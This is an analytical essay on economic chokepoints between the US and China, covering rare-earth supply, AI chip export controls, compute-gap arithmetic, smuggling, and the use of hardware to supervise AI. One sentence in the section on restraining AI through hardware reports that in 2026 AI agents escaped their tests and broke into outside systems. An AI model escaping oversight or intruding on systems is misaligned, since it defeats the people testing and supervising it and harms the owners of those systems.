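Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets. A new mine takes nine years, so they could face eight years of shortage. Fishman quotes a much more optimistic forecast from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the United States can end China's rare-earth leverage in two years. That would leave one year of shortage. Recycling and using weaker magnets would shorten either shortage, but several years of exposure is still far longer than Washington was willing to bear in 2025.

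Camba's argument about replaceability is stronger, for a reason the essay mentions only briefly. Dysprosium oxide will be the same product in 2035 as it is today, so a refinery that learns to make it has caught up for good. In Krugman's terms, China is a leader with a zero rate of innovation in this product, whereas TSMC keeps adding new nodes. Fishman also judges that the main American chokepoints are far harder to overcome than China's. The comparison therefore probably holds if each side cuts the other off completely for ten or fifteen years.

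Neither government has come close to that. In 2025 each used its chokepoint to make the other relax its controls, and success depended on how much damage the chokepoint could do within months. By that measure China did at least as well as the United States. Camba acknowledges that the United States paused its rule on subsidiaries in response to the rare-earth threat, and Fishman adds that Washington also began to ease restrictions on Nvidia's advanced chips. Even a chokepoint that would wear out in ten years can serve this purpose if the other side gives way in four weeks.

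The two kinds of control also affect potential competitors differently. American restrictions on chipmaking machines have stayed in place for years, so a Chinese toolmaker can count on having customers while it learns. China has cut off rare earths for months at a time and then resumed sales at prices that a new refinery in Australia or Texas cannot match. Chinese rare earths are easier to replace than lithography machines, but the reason to replace them disappears whenever sales resume, unless governments promise to pay the higher price for many years.

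## Controls on AI chips since 2022: the value of a lead that may not last

Even a temporary lead in AI chips could be worth a great deal. Suppose that every year brings a 10 per cent chance of an event, such as a war or a breakthrough in AI, in which superior computing power would be decisive. The chance that the event comes before a lead of T years runs out is

1 − 0.9^T

or 41 per cent for a five-year lead and 65 per cent for a ten-year lead. If the yearly chance is 30 per cent, these figures rise to 83 and 97 per cent, so the second five years add little. People who expect such an event soon therefore worry less about when the lead will end than about how large it is now.

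### Four years of chip rules

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. Under the 2022 rules, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, cut the speed of that exchange from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

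Since October 2023 the rules have limited total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. They also limit TPP relative to the chip's area, so that a company cannot sell one powerful chip as several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20 chip for China. It calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

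| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | New limits that also cover the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory for China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with limits on computing power for most countries |
| Spring 2025 | Licences for the H20; announcement that the Diffusion Rule will not apply |
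| August 2025 | Approval of the H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15 per cent of proceeds for the government |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, with a 25 per cent tariff |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for chips below 21,000 TPP. China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received, and a laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The main limit in 2023 was 4,800 TPP. An increase to 21,000 in 27 months is more than 90 per cent a year,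 about as fast as the supercomputer thresholds rose in the 1990s, though an H200 still needs a licence.

The government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. This is legally uncertain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licences. Although sales were permitted, a Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

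### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres, since the chips did not have to enter China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that restricted this on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

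An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors. If these were A100s, as outside analysts generally believe, their combined TPP was about 125 million, ten times the limit. The rule therefore allows ordinary business use but not the training of a leading model. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to use them together.

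Smuggling is harder to measure. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power use of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If that figure includes the power used by the rest of each server, it amounts to roughly a million chips.

Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its first destination, so only China counts a server shipped through Malaysia as trade between the two. Much of this trade is legal, because it includes ordinary servers. But the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion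 or more in 2026. Their inference from price is reasonable, but they cannot tell from price which chips a server contained or whether those chips needed a licence.

### From years of lag to computing power

As in Krugman's model of a constant gap, a lag costs the follower more when the product improves faster. If performance per dollar grows by a factor g each year and the follower is L years behind, then

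leader's performance per dollar ÷ follower's = g^L

If computing power per dollar grows by 30 per cent a year (g = 1.3), a Chinese company five years behind would have to spend about 3.7 times as much (1.3^5) for the same computing power. At 40 per cent a year, it would have to spend about 5.4 times as much (1.4^5). These figures assume that the follower manufactures as cheaply as the leader once did, so SMIC's low yields would make the true cost higher.

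Recent growth in performance per chip has been faster. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its B200, which reached most customers in 2025, can perform about 2,250 trillion. That is growth of 48 per cent a year. The B200 costs much more, however, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly. The table shows the leader's advantage at each rate.

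| Yearly growth | 4 years behind | 5 years behind | 8 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| 40% | 3.8 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| 48% | 4.8 | 7.1 | 23.0 |

Estimates by David Feith of the Hudson Institute are a check on these numbers. He puts Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, and says Huawei's newest chip in 2026 was still behind Nvidia's H100 of 2022. At 48 per cent growth a year, a lag of a little over four years produces a gap of about five times, the low end of his range. Feith says the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. At the same growth rate, that would mean a lag of about seven years, close to SMIC's lag behind TSMC in manufacturing.

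A government can make up for a gap in price by spending more. It can also run less efficient chips if it has enough electricity, and Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge that China leads in energy. But spending doesn't help if the factories cannot make enough chips. The total gap is

compute ratio = ratio of chip numbers × ratio of performance per chip

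The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. If each American chip is five to eight times as powerful as a Chinese one, the United States would be getting four to six times as many chips, so China's limited output would matter about as much as the inferiority of its chips. The institute estimated that the advantage would fall below 4 to 1 if Nvidia could sell China its B30A, a reduced version of its newest design. American export policy therefore mattered more in 2026 than any plausible improvement in Chinese factories.

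### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group extends this comparison to 2030 under two policy scenarios. It divides all the AI computing power installed in the United States by all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. The transactional policy lets Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, Washington stops remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. Rhodium then varies how well China expands its own chip production.

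| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement would make the American advantage in 2030 more than three times as large as the transactional policy would if Chinese production grows slowly, but only about 1.7 times as large if it grows quickly. Export controls on chips therefore work much better when controls on chipmaking machines also succeed.

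Rhodium thinks either policy would first require ending smuggling and unregulated rental, and that the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. Trump might fear Chinese retaliation too much to enforce the controls fully, while Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance. The United States could then lose much of the advantage of denial without gaining Chinese dependence.

### Seven times the compute, but a few months' lead

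The gap between the best American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Goujon and colleagues judged in August 2026 that the United States and its allies dominated semiconductors and cloud computing but were at parity with China in AI models. In *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November, Dan Wang estimated that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead, with about seven times China's computing power. Avi Parrack, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), put the computing ratio at 9 to 1 and the research lead at a few months.

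These figures are easier to reconcile if one turns compute into time. If the computing power behind the best models grows by a factor G each year, then

years of lead = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(G)

If G is 4, roughly the rate of the past decade, a sevenfold advantage gives a lead of about 17 months. But many companies share a country's chips and use most of them to serve customers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which gives a lead of about 11 months, close to Wang's estimate. Chinese laboratories can reduce the gap further by reading published research and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

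The compute gap would still matter if the two sides' models were equally good. A country with nine times the compute can run about nine times as many copies of its model for research, business or the military. Parrack considers this capacity the more reliable part of the American advantage, because even a copied model needs chips to run.

### If AI speeds up its own development

A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI systems began doing most of the research that improves AI. Full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible, but Rhodium Group thinks it may be near. According to Rhodium, the AI company Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls believe the United States has limited time to use its compute lead before that happens.

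CNAS (2025) argued that a lead in compute reinforces itself, because the leader can run more of the experiments that make the next models better. In *The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If they are right, it matters little whether China has its own EUV machines in 2040.

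Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute allows about 1.9 times the research speed, roughly the square root. Speed rises less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. An American laboratory working 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one would extend its lead by almost 11 months of Chinese research time every year.

If the lead had accumulated like this since 2022, however, Chinese models would now be several years behind instead of several months. CNAS predicted in July 2025 that the capability gap would widen, but estimates for 2026 do not clearly show that it has. People did most AI research during those years, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when AI does it. But a faster leader still gains little if its rival can copy the results. Parrack acknowledges that theft of models or research secrets could erase much of the American lead overnight,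 and that the leading laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign government. For anyone who expects a decisive lead, protecting the laboratories is therefore as urgent as controlling chips.

### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue that stricter controls would accelerate China's self-reliance and the United States should instead keep China dependent on American chips. Nvidia would profit from this policy, but some evidence supports the argument. CSIS finds that Chinese chip buyers have turned increasingly to domestic suppliers since 2022 and attributes the change to the controls, though it admits comprehensive data are lacking.

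But the Chinese government does not want this dependence. After Washington approved the H20, Beijing raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia designed for China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its 2020 antitrust terms also require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of processors, which would help them prepare for a cutoff. Beijing seems willing to accept American chips while it needs them and to exclude them once Chinese companies can make adequate substitutes.

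Rhodium's scenarios allow a rough test of the self-reliance argument. The assumption most favourable to the argument is that strict controls would make China's production grow quickly, while it would grow slowly under the transactional policy. Even then, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and in 2027 it would be larger under strict enforcement than under the transactional policy. The argument is stronger for the years after 2030, because China could still lose access to American chips it rents but not to chips from its own factories. The choice between the policies therefore depends on whether one expects the decisive years to come before or after 2030.

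### Restraining AI through its hardware

A chokepoint could also help governments slow or supervise AI development. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues point out that officials can count chips, find large data centres and deny chips to buyers who break the rules. They can do so mainly because so few companies make advanced chips. If China had a complete supply chain of its own, other governments might not know how many AI processors it was producing, and could not withhold any. They would therefore lose an opportunity to make and enforce agreements about AI.

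This became a practical concern in 2026, when AI agents repeatedly escaped their tests and broke into outside systems. Industry leaders including Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk then called for slower development. Parrack argues that the United States could slow its research and still match China's pace because it has more compute. Supporters of strict controls reason that the United States can slow down only if it slows China too.

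An agreement would be more stable than a race in which one side hopes to stay ahead. But if China expects its own chip production to improve, it has a reason to wait, because it could negotiate later from a stronger position. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual agreement. Such a threat makes waiting less attractive to China, but China can respond by restricting rare earth exports.

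Smuggling is a more serious problem for the window argument. If SemiAnalysis is right, about a million restricted chips reached China even though Nvidia designed them and TSMC made nearly all of them. Concentrated production let Washington impose controls, but officials still did not know where chips went after their first sale. Supervision would need better tracking, perhaps chips that report their location, built in while there is still one main supplier. Using the same chokepoint to keep China behind also makes Beijing less likely to trust American monitoring and gives it another reason to build factories that nobody else can inspect.

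### Whether chips help to protect Taiwan

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because China would lose a vital source of chips if it attacked the island, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend it. China could not simply capture TSMC's factories and keep them running, because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts, materials and software. On this argument, a chokepoint is valuable even if nobody uses it, and moving advanced chipmaking to other countries would make war more likely.

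Export controls weaken the part of the silicon shield that restrains China. A threat to withhold chips deters only if the target would otherwise receive them, and China already cannot buy TSMC's best AI processors. A war would still cut China off from other advanced chips, such as the phone processor Xiaomi introduced in 2025, which TSMC made on its 3 nm process, but each new restriction reduces what China would lose. TSMC's factories in Arizona may likewise reduce what the United States would lose, though they still make only a small part of the company's output.

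A temporary chokepoint also affects when a war is most likely. If China expects to make enough advanced chips itself in 2040, its reliance on Taiwan's chips gives it a reason to postpone an attack until then. The delay is valuable because governments and their aims can change in fifteen years. The danger is greater if China comes to believe that the American lead in AI is about to become permanent. It would then have less to lose from a war that stopped production in Taiwan, because American AI depends on that production far more than Chinese AI does.

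### Farrell's warning about general use

The arguments for using chokepoints mostly consider one government's choice at a time. Henry Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, asks what happens when every major government makes the same choice. With Yeling Tan and Abraham Newman, his co-author on weaponised interdependence, he argues that policymakers "focus on capabilities rather than strategy". Each government counts the chokepoints it holds and those it faces, then tries to hold more and face fewer.

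Farrell compares the result to the security dilemma, an idea he takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. A country arms itself for protection, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in turn, and all of them end up less safe. Chokepoints can have the same effect, which other scholars call the "economic security dilemma". The American rule of September 2025 on subsidiaries, and the export restrictions China imposed in reply on rare earths and Nexperia's chips, fit this description well.

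The controls also put third countries at risk. If the MATCH Act stopped ASML's sales of DUV machines to China, Beijing could retaliate by withholding rare earths. Farrell describes a scenario by European researchers in which the Pentagon comes to see losing control of ASML's machines as a threat comparable to nuclear proliferation, and Washington seeks a share in governing the company. An ally that fears this has a reason to reduce its dependence on American technology. Allies' reactions can therefore weaken a chokepoint even if China never learns to build the machines.

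The criticism is less helpful to a government that must decide alone. If Washington gave up its chip controls, China would gain computing power at once and could still restrict rare earths. Jervis thought the dilemma was milder when other countries could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A stockpile of dysprosium or a second refinery protects its owner without depriving China of anything it needs, while a ban on lithography machines works by holding China back. Governments could therefore take many more defensive measures without provoking the reaction Farrell fears. His warning applies most strongly to controls that governments impose to bargain, such as those Washington and Beijing exchanged in 2025. It applies less to controls on AI chips, whose supporters want to keep computing power from China whether or not Beijing offers anything in return.
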